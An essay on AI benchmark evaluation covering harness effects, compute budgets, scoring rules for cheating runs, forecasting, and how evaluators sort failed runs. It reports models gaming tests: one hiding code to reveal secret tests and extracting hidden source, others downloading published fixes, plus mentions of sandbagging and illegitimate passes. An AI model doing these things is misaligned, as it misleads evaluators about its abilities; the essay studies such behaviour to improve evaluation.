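ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. A model's score can depend heavily on whether the harness keeps the model's earlier thoughts. OpenAI tried to explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games. After every move, the official harness threw away the private reasoning that led to the move. The model could see a list of past moves with brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

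OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it (*compaction*). On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the explanation makes sense, since a player who forgets every plan after one move will struggle to learn a game.

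The benchmark's own makers later found a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping the reasoning and compacting the record. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

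| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart, but at low effort the gap is 80 points. Extra computation cannot explain these gaps. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, and on the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The adapter only preserved what the model had already worked out and added no information about the games.

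ARC Prize holds that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is the relevant one for judging whether Astra can solve these games at all.

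Comparing scores from the two harnesses can be misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is the fair figure to compare. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the reported jump came from the change of harness.

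### Computation

UK AISI has published the widest study of how scores depend on the token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. They used one simple scaffold throughout, summarised the record when it grew too long, and let the models submit as many answers as they liked. They then worked out, for every smaller budget, how many tasks each model had already solved by that point. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they compared the usual published budget with their own:

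| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

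The small gains have different causes. On the two software benchmarks, the usual budgets were already large, and the researchers less than doubled them. On HealthBench, they used more than 600 times the usual budget, but scores barely rose. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps most when a model can search, use tools and check its own work, though they note that a different scaffold might also produce larger gains on HealthBench. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, gains varied widely between models, and the average for FrontierMath is based on only 12 problems.

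The gain from a larger token budget depends as much on the starting budget as on the benchmark. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is consistent with the table, because most of that gain comes before the budget reaches the usual published level. It also fits METR's finding that going from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely helped Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

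Small token budgets particularly lower estimates of time horizons. Tasks that take people longer tend to require more tokens from a model, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. On its narrow cybersecurity tasks, AISI put the 80% horizon of leading models at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so progress also appeared faster, with a trend about 60% steeper across the past year's models.

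### Extra attempts and feedback

A large budget helps partly because it lets the model try again. In their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right. This added between 6 points (on FrontierMath) and 17 points (on Humanity's Last Exam) to the score for the first answer alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the model learned after each answer whether it was right.

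How much of this counts as ability is debatable. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, so a model that keeps trying until the tests pass is doing what a programmer would do. But someone who asks an expert question usually has no one to check the answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

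Evaluators can also split a token budget into several attempts, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. With the same total number of tokens, using ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse because each short attempt had too few tokens to make much progress.

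### The scoring rule

Sometimes the largest change in a score comes after the model has finished working. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

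METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving the runs out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

The model's outputs are the same in all three calculations. The estimates differ so much because METR has few long tasks, and those tasks largely determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Without the runs in which the model cheated, several of the most informative long tasks had no data.

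None of the three rules is clearly right. When a model cheats, counting the run as a success gives it credit for doing the task honestly, which it has not shown it can do. Counting the run as a failure ignores that the model may never have tried to do the task honestly. Leaving the run out avoids both errors only if the model would have done about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the rest, and there is little reason to expect this if it cheats mainly when a task is hard.

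The effect of the scoring rule also depends on the rest of the test setup. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. In 71% of attempts in Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models used their internet access to download the published repair for the bug they were supposed to fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. Had they kept the runs, the scores would have largely measured how well the models could find the answer online.

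### Why no single correction factor exists

It would be convenient if an evaluator could take a score from a quick test and add a standard allowance for poor elicitation. This would work if each score were the sum of one number for the model and another for the protocol:

*S*(*m*, *p*) = *A*(*m*) + *B*(*p*)

Changing the protocol from *p* to *p′* would then add *B*(*p′*) − *B*(*p*) to every model's score, and researchers could measure that amount once and use it everywhere. Starace's results do not fit this. On the same harder questions and with the same tools, switching from Planner-Actor-Rater to plan-then-execute lowered Haiku's score by 20 points and raised Gemini's by 11, so no single correction can be right for both. Starace also formally tested whether the scaffolds had the same effect on every model and rejected that hypothesis, whichever way the faulty runs were handled. *SciWorkBench*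 (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, likewise found that neither Claude Code nor Codex was consistently better across the four models it tested with both.

The effects of separate changes can't simply be added together either. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort. Raising the effort to maximum added 45 points, and switching to the Provider Adapter harness instead added 80. Making both changes gave 98.6%, rather than the 143% you would get by adding both gains, because more effort made almost no difference once the harness let the model keep its reasoning.

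In these experiments, the largest changes in score mostly came from obstacles in the test, such as a harness that discards the model's reasoning, a poor connection to the benchmark or a budget that ends the work early. How evaluators treat cheating can matter just as much, although that dispute is about what should count as success. Once a harness works properly and the budget is generous, further changes often make too little difference to detect. There are exceptions, such as Haiku and Gemini in Starace's experiment, and an evaluator cannot tell in advance whether a new model will be one of them.

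The evaluator therefore has to estimate the gap for the particular model and tasks by changing one part of the protocol at a time and rerunning the original set-up. This takes more tasks than many benchmarks have. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison of single runs on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five.

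## What a failed prediction tells us

Evaluators start to suspect a test when a model does worse on it than somebody predicted, though nobody looks for an explanation if everyone expected the model to fail. How much evaluators should conclude from an unexpected failure depends on how good the prediction was and what other assumptions it relied on.

### Where predictions come from

The simplest way to predict a score is to extend a trend. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If the best model today has a horizon of *h*₀ and the horizon doubles every *D* days, the predicted horizon after *t* days is

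*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Metvara's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, a time horizon of five hours would grow to about 36 hours in a year, but the two ends of the interval give 57 and 25 hours. A model that reached 28 hours would therefore fall short of the central prediction but still be within the range. METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its 2026 set, and the times for the rest are estimates.

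Another way to predict a result is to infer it from other benchmarks, assuming that a model that does well on some hard tests will do well on similar ones. People can also forecast the result explicitly by weighing whatever evidence they have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025.

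### Agent scores forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, combined a trend with an inference from another measure. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. They fitted a straight line to predict the leading models' ratings from their release dates, then an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from ratings:

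rating = *c* × date + *d*

score = σ(*e* × rating + *f*)

They checked the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. For leading models, the typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. In some of these checks they predicted only two months ahead, so those checks are weak evidence about a forecast for the following year.

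Pimpale and colleagues also had to decide how much elicitation to assume. In their own simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. They therefore made a low-elicitation forecast using only results from their scaffold, and a high-elicitation forecast that added the best results from public leaderboards. The table compares both with the survey's median forecast and with the best scores that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity competition tasks. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

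| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 (five of seven tasks) |

Most of these forecasts were too low, and only the SWE-bench forecasts of 87% and 88% were too high. But the low-elicitation forecast was about simple scaffolds, so the best published score is the wrong comparison for it. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives a better one, reporting results for current models in a scaffold with little more than a command line. SWE-bench, which runs the leaderboard, does not tune this scaffold for higher scores. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8%, about 23 points above the low-elicitation forecast.

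Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts implied an elicitation gap of 33 points, but the actual gap between the simple scaffold and the best published score was about 4 points. The two simple scaffolds differ, and most of the top models in the newer test ran with high reasoning settings. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for this extra computation in their method and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too conservative. Still, an evaluator who relied on the old gap in early 2026 would have blamed far too much of a low score on poor elicitation. A model that scored 54% with a simple scaffold would have looked on track, even though several models were scoring above 70% with that kind of scaffold.

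It is hard to tell why scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the forecast. Epoch AI considered whether faulty problems had held scores down, but other analyses put the error rate at only 5% to 10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The remaining explanations were that models still lacked some of the ability or that the result was partly chance. Weak elicitation seems unlikely to have held down the best published score, since developers work hard to do well on this benchmark. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group's separate forecast was also too high, at 85% by mid-2025, when the best model reached 74.5%.

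By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in the same kind of simple scaffold, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. This score suggests that few of the problems were impossible, unless the newer model had memorised published fixes. It does not show whether a 2025 model could have reached 87% with better elicitation.

### A time horizon predicted from other benchmarks

In February 2026, a forecaster on a public forum tried to predict METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's other scores. The forecaster started with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into a single ability score. The forecaster added four benchmarks to the index and fitted a line between the ability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons for eight models from 2025. The line gave a surprisingly high figure for Opus 4.6, largely because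 of one very high score on a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published the most flattering results, so settled on a guess of about 8.7 hours.

METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figure to 11 hours and 59 minutes. The forecaster had used horizons from before the correction, so 14.5 hours is arguably the fairer comparison, but the guess was too low either way. Poor elicitation of Opus 4.6 cannot explain why the guess was too low, because it would have lowered METR's result. At most, METR might have under-elicited the eight earlier models, which would have lowered the forecaster's line.

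The gap between the predicted 8.7 hours and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 may be noise, since METR's confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Even the direction of the error depends on how METR analyses the runs. Excluding the tasks METR has published lowers the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Adjusting the full set for errors in the human times gives 7 hours and 38 minutes, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain. By either figure, the prediction was too high rather than too low. Someone could then have blamed the shortfall on poor elicitation, even though the model's runs were the same.

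METR's curve can also move unexpectedly. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve had sloped more gently to account for occasional failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The same method made the opposite error with another model. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, the forecaster added its scores and refitted the line, which predicted a time horizon of 11 hours. METR measured about 6.4 hours, with a confidence interval of 3.9 to 11.6 hours. The forecaster had expected some shortfall because the previous Gemini model had scored 18.5% below its fitted value.

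An evaluator who always blamed low results like Gemini's on poor elicitation, but accepted high results like Opus's as they stand, would overestimate models on average. Here the forecasting method is an obvious possible explanation, since its predictions were too high for Gemini and too low for Opus, and its estimates changed substantially when one model was added.

### What the failure refutes

Suppose someone claims that a model can do a task and predicts that it will pass a test. The claim alone does not imply the prediction. One also has to assume that the scaffold works, that the task is solvable, that the scoring program recognises a correct answer, and so on. These are *auxiliary assumptions*, which are about the test and not about the model's ability. If *H* is the claim, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and *P* is the prediction, the argument is:

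1. If *H* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ are all true, then *P* is true.
2. *P* is false.
3. Therefore at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false.

Logic alone can't show which assumption behind a failed prediction is wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no experiment in physics tests a single hypothesis in isolation. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general, saying that people can hold on to any belief, whatever happens, if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs.

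The problem has also had serious consequences in court. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* discusses the trial of Lucia de B., in which the court wanted to know whether so many medical incidents could have occurred during her shifts by chance. The statistician Henk Elffers calculated a tiny probability, but he had to assume, for example, that an incident was equally likely on every shift. The paper argues that without independent support for such assumptions, the improbable result might just as well show that they were wrong. After a failed AI test, we can likewise reject either the claim or something assumed in testing it.

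Listing the assumptions in advance helps, but *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) notes, following Duhem, that no list is certain to be complete. For example, before OpenAI examined its poor results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, few people would have thought to list the assumption that the harness lets the model keep its reasoning between moves.

Two recent papers propose that evaluators state more of these assumptions. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators should set out their theory of a capability and treat a benchmark score as evidence from which to infer that capability. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes working out what a claimed capability requires before building the benchmark, then checking whether the scoring could distinguish that capability from simpler behaviour. Both proposals reduce the number of excuses that evaluators discover only after a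 failure, but they can't eliminate them.

### Meehl's scheme applied to an AI test

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave a more detailed version of the argument in 1990. He was frustrated that psychologists could rescue almost any theory from a bad result. On a later lecture handout, Meehl (2003) writes the scheme as

*T* · [*Taux* · *Cp* · *Ai* · *Cn*] → (*O*₁ ⊃ *O*₂)

The dots mean "and", and the part in brackets contains the auxiliary assumptions. If everything on the left is true, then whenever one observes *O*₁, one should also observe *O*₂. Here is how the terms might apply to a prediction that a model will solve a two-hour programming task:

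| Term | Meaning in Meehl's scheme | In the AI test |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | The theory of interest | The model can do two-hour programming tasks |
| *Taux* | Other theories on which the experiment relies | Human working time is a good guide to difficulty for a model |
| *Cp* | Nothing else interferes (*ceteris paribus*) | The model tries to solve the task, and no outside fault ends the run |
| *Ai* | Assumptions about the instruments | The scaffold carries out commands properly, and the scoring program accepts correct solutions |
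| *Cn* | The stated particulars of the experiment | The evaluator used the stated model version, settings and token budget |
| *O*₁ | The first observation | The model receives the task |
| *O*₂ | The second observation | The model solves it |

Problems described earlier fit into different rows. OpenCode's limit on answer length was a fault in the instruments. Starace planned to leave the models' reasoning on, so anyone who relied on that plan would have had a false belief about the particulars. Poor elicitation has no row of its own. It could mean a bad scaffold (*Ai*), a refusal that a different prompt would have avoided (*Cp*), or a mistaken belief that a plain prompt is enough to bring out the ability (*Taux*). Calling a model "under-elicited" therefore doesn't identify which assumption was false.

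The assumption that nothing else interferes is especially hard to check, because it covers an open-ended list of possible causes. Rubin (2025) explains that, for this sort of reason, the philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that theories about causes can never be logically refuted. Researchers have to judge which part of the scheme is most likely to be false.

Running more tests does not necessarily make that judgement easier. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) lists ten factors that distort studies of weak theories in psychology. Their effects are usually large, variable and unknown in size, and some raise results while others lower them. Meehl concluded that the usual literature review is close to uninterpretable. AI tests have a similar problem, since weak scaffolds lower scores while cheating and memorised answers raise them. Counting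 passes and failures across many tests reveals little if nobody knows how large these effects are.

Meehl's remedy was to predict a number or a narrow range instead of just a direction, so that predictions can fail more clearly. The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified meets this standard better than a forecast that scores will rise. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of when AI will reach expert level on RE-Bench meets it much less well. Their best guess was December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The evidence may justify such a wide interval, but it would take years for the forecast to fail.

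Meehl also observed in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) that weak theories in psychology tend to fade away as people lose interest, without anyone refuting or confirming them. Claims about AI models may be even more prone to this, because once a newer model passes the test, few people have a reason to find out whether the old one could have passed.

### Where the blame can fall

When a model does worse than predicted, the main possible explanations are these:

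- The model lacks the ability.
- The evaluators elicited it poorly, for example with a weak scaffold or too small a budget.
- The task is broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its systems. Some need network access, and others rely on incompatible software versions.
- The task is unrepresentative of the tasks that the claim is about. METR (2026) reports that time horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and research tasks, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Failing to click through a menu therefore says little about whether a model can write software.
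- The model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.
- The forecast was too high.

A failed prediction can have more than one cause. The model might have a weak version of the ability, the scaffold might be poor, and the forecast might be overconfident. Chance can also cause a failure, even in a perfect test.

Unlike the other explanations, a bad forecast is possible even when the test worked properly. If a forecaster predicts 88% and the model scores 81%, the model can still do most of the tasks, and only the estimate of how many was wrong. An evaluator who starts by looking for faults in the test can easily miss the error in the forecast.

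### How far one failure should change the estimate

Logic can't say which explanation is right, but probability can say how much the failure should count. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a model can do a task, and the model then fails the test. Assume that a model without the ability always fails. Let *u* be the chance that a model *with* the ability would fail anyway, whether because of a bad scaffold, a broken task, sandbagging or bad luck. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the ability after all:

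P(can | failed) = 0.8*u* / (0.8*u* + 0.2)

The numerator is the chance that the model has the ability and fails. The denominator is that chance plus the 0.2 chance that the model lacks the ability, in which case it is certain to fail.

| Chance *u* that a capable model fails | Probability that the model can do the task, after a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

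If a capable model would rarely fail the test, one failure makes the ability unlikely. If a capable model would always fail it, the estimate stays at 80% after a failure. Two people who agree on the starting estimate and the result can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about *u*.

Even if each possible excuse for a failure is unlikely, together they can leave a model more likely than not to have the ability. Suppose a capable model passes only if four independent conditions hold, such as a working scaffold and a solvable task, and each has a 90% chance of holding. Then *u* is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, and the probability that the model has the ability, given that it failed, is 0.58.

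The starting estimate also matters. If *u* is 0.1, someone who was 95% sure before the failure would still be 66% sure after it. That is reasonable if the 95% came from a method with a good record, but the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and METR's horizons were wrong by enough that such confidence is hard to justify.

The value of *u* also has to come from something other than the failure. If an evaluator puts *u* at 0.1 before the test, then raises it to 0.5 after the failure because the model could surely do the task and so the test must have been worse than it seemed, the probability of the ability goes from 0.29 to 0.67 without any new evidence. The failure does make a fault in the test more likely. If a faulty scaffold were the only way for a capable model to fail, and the scaffold had a 10% chance of being faulty, that chance would rise to 36% after the failure (0.1 / 0.28). But the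 calculation that gave 0.29 already takes this into account, so raising *u* counts the failure twice.

Repeating the test helps only if the possible causes of failure change between attempts. With *u* at 0.5, three failures from independent causes would lower the probability to 0.33. If one bad scaffold caused all three, they would be no more informative than a single failure, and the probability would stay at 0.67.

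A model can also pass a test without having the capability being tested. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on its longest tasks illegitimate. Evaluators therefore need to check unexpected passes too, for cheating or a faulty scoring program.

One way to estimate *u* is to compare a model's results in two scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested several OpenAI models in Codex and in Terminus-2, a plainer command-line scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved 54.7% of the tasks in Codex and 50.5% in Terminus-2. If solving a task in Codex shows that the model can do it, then in Terminus-2 GPT-5.4 failed at least about 8% of the tasks it could do (4.2 / 54.7). The smaller GPT-5.4 nano solved 52.1% in Codex and 37.4% in Terminus-2, so in Terminus-2 it failed at least 28% of the tasks it could do.

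If we start from the same estimate of 80% and use these minimum values for *u*, a failure in Terminus-2 would leave a 23% chance that GPT-5.4 could do the task and a 53% chance that nano could. An evaluator who had measured *u* only on GPT-5.4 would have concluded too soon that nano couldn't do the task.

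## How evaluators sort failed runs

Comparing scaffolds can show how often a capable model fails a test, but not why a particular run failed. To find out, evaluators read the *transcript*, the record of what the model wrote and what its tools returned. METR's 2024 guidelines set out a procedure for this, which requires evaluators to say which runs failed because of poor elicitation so that others can check their judgement.

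### METR's procedure

METR wants a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without making the evaluator do all of it first. It gives three reasons for not just testing the model as it is. Someone who steals the model, or works at the company that made it, could train it further. If the company releases it widely, users will try many approaches the evaluator never thought of. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

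The evaluator practises on a development set of tasks and gets the score from a separate test set, in five steps:

1. Train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available.
2. Run it on the development set, read the failed runs and fix the most important causes of failure.
3. Repeat until every spurious failure has a fix. The evaluator must also have dealt with all the other major types of failure, or with the five biggest causes if new types keep appearing.
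4. Run the model on the test set. Where a run fails for a spurious reason, fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the run continue, or count the run as a success.
5. Leave the remaining failures as failures.

Much therefore depends on which failures the evaluator calls spurious. METR distinguishes three classes:

| Class | What defines it | Some of METR's examples |
|---|---|---|
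| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on almost any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds; the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions; the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its budget left |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a tricky technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might cause problems on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool cannot read one particular website |

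The distinction between spurious and real failures is sometimes subtle. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date, the failure is spurious, since one line added to every prompt would fix it, but if it lacks a fact that matters only to one task, the failure is real. A model that misjudges how many tokens its plans will use has a real limitation if it guesses too high about as often as too low. If it always errs in the same direction, METR would class the failure as spurious. When failures involve tradeoffs, the evaluator can either treat them as spurious or try to fix them on the development set and accept whatever failures remain.

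METR's label "real" is slightly misleading, because it also covers failures that a better scaffold might prevent if someone spent a long time building it. A "real" failure is one that nobody knows how to fix easily, which doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

METR always counts failures caused by bugs in the software or the task as spurious. It gives three tests for whether a failure that comes from the model's habits is spurious too. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake. It should be possible to train GPT-4 to identify examples of the mistake accurately. And the mistake should occur repeatedly, mostly in the same direction.

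These mainly test whether a mistake is easy to recognise. Even if it is, the model might still have failed the task without it. A teacher can easily see that a student gave up on a problem too early, but the student might have got it wrong anyway.

METR also proposes that a third party read the test transcripts, along with a summary of what went wrong in each run the evaluator counts as a failure. The reviewer checks that the failure was real, was a tradeoff, or was left unfixed for another acceptable reason, such as never having appeared on the development set. This protects against an evaluator who tries too little elicitation, but much less against one who is too generous, because the summaries cover only the runs that remain failures.

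METR acknowledged that, when it wrote the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the three classes are natural groups or behave as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### A trial on GPT-4o

METR later sorted the failures of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 77 tasks. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. The most common mistakes were bad reasoning (43 runs), a badly flawed plan (25) and submitting an answer too early (18).

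METR also tested whether fixing a spurious mistake would turn a failure into a success. It took ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. METR went back to that point in each run, had the model generate several possible next actions, and picked the first one without the mistake. It then let the run continue and repeated this whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs succeeded.

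This is some evidence that the "spurious" category is meaningful, but ten runs are very few. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. METR had also picked a mistake that it expected to be easy to fix, and some of the four runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without help. On the other hand, METR corrected only one type of mistake. Three of the six runs that still failed got stuck repeating the same action, which METR's guidelines also class as spurious. If METR had fixed that too, up to three more runs might have succeeded.

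The result also shows a problem with the fourth step of the procedure, where METR lets evaluators either correct a run or count it as a success. For these ten runs, correcting the mistake gave four successes, while counting them as successes would have given ten.

### The o1 case

The best-known use of the method came a few months later, when METR tested an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning model o1. OpenAI (2024) describes the tests in o1's system card (safety report). In METR's basic scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than an already public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 did better than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had done in the basic scaffold, and about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt.

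Even then, METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR did not know which tool-use format OpenAI had trained o1 on, so some of these failures may have had little to do with the model's abilities. o1 had also solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve. For these reasons, METR did not treat the score as a good upper bound on what o1 could do.

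METR had reached a similar conclusion about o1-preview after about two weeks of testing early versions of the model family. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, published in September 2024, METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limitations.

A METR researcher later commented that the organisation's criteria for "spurious" failures were rather broad. Judging by experiments with earlier models, the researcher estimated that a small amount of effort would fix about half of such issues. If so, about half of the failures that METR called spurious did not meet the definition in its own guidelines, which requires an easy fix, and easy fixes would have raised o1's score by less than the label implies.

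Take an invented model that succeeds in 40% of its runs, and suppose that 70% of its failures are spurious, as METR estimated for o1. If *s* is the original success rate, *q* the share of failures that are spurious and *f* the share of those that become successes, the corrected rate is

*s′* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q* × *f*

Spurious failures make up 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of all runs, so the corrected success rate depends heavily on *f*:

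| What happens to the spurious failures | *f* | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fixes them | 0 | 40% |
| Half get a fix, and 40% of those runs then succeed | 0.2 | 48% |
| Half get a fix, and all of those runs then succeed | 0.5 | 61% |
| All become successes, or the evaluator counts them as successes | 1 | 82% |

The same set of transcripts can therefore support a claimed success rate of 40%, 61% or 82%. The 40% figure is the score observed under one protocol, while the other two are predictions of the score with better elicitation. The 61% figure is optimistic because it assumes that every run with a fix succeeds. In METR's trial with GPT-4o, only four in ten did. At that rate, the invented model would still fall just short of a 50% threshold.

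### Failures caused by the task

Sometimes the fault is in the task, as when the scoring program rejects a correct answer or the instructions leave out something the tests require. Evaluators can check for these faults more easily, because they can read the task and its tests without guessing what the model would have done in other circumstances. Several recent audits suggest that such faults are common.

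OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were so narrow that they rejected many working solutions.

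OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the problems it examined, but it examined only problems that o3 had trouble with. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, have serious flaws, so earlier estimates of 5% to 10% look too low.

OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. That is hard to reconcile with Claude Opus 5's later score of 97.0%. If that score covers all 500 problems, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Perhaps OpenAI's engineers were too pessimistic about some of them, or Opus 5 had memorised the published fixes, which contained the details needed to pass the tests.

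OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that the tasks come from real software projects, which makes some of them too strict, too vague or misleading.

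OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on the benchmark, so independent checks matter. In the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a contributor who audited the whole set estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some tests, for example, require the model to guess the exact names the original programmers used. The estimate is lower than OpenAI's figure, though a task can be broken without being unsolvable. Both audits suggest that a model working honestly could not get a perfect score.

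Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

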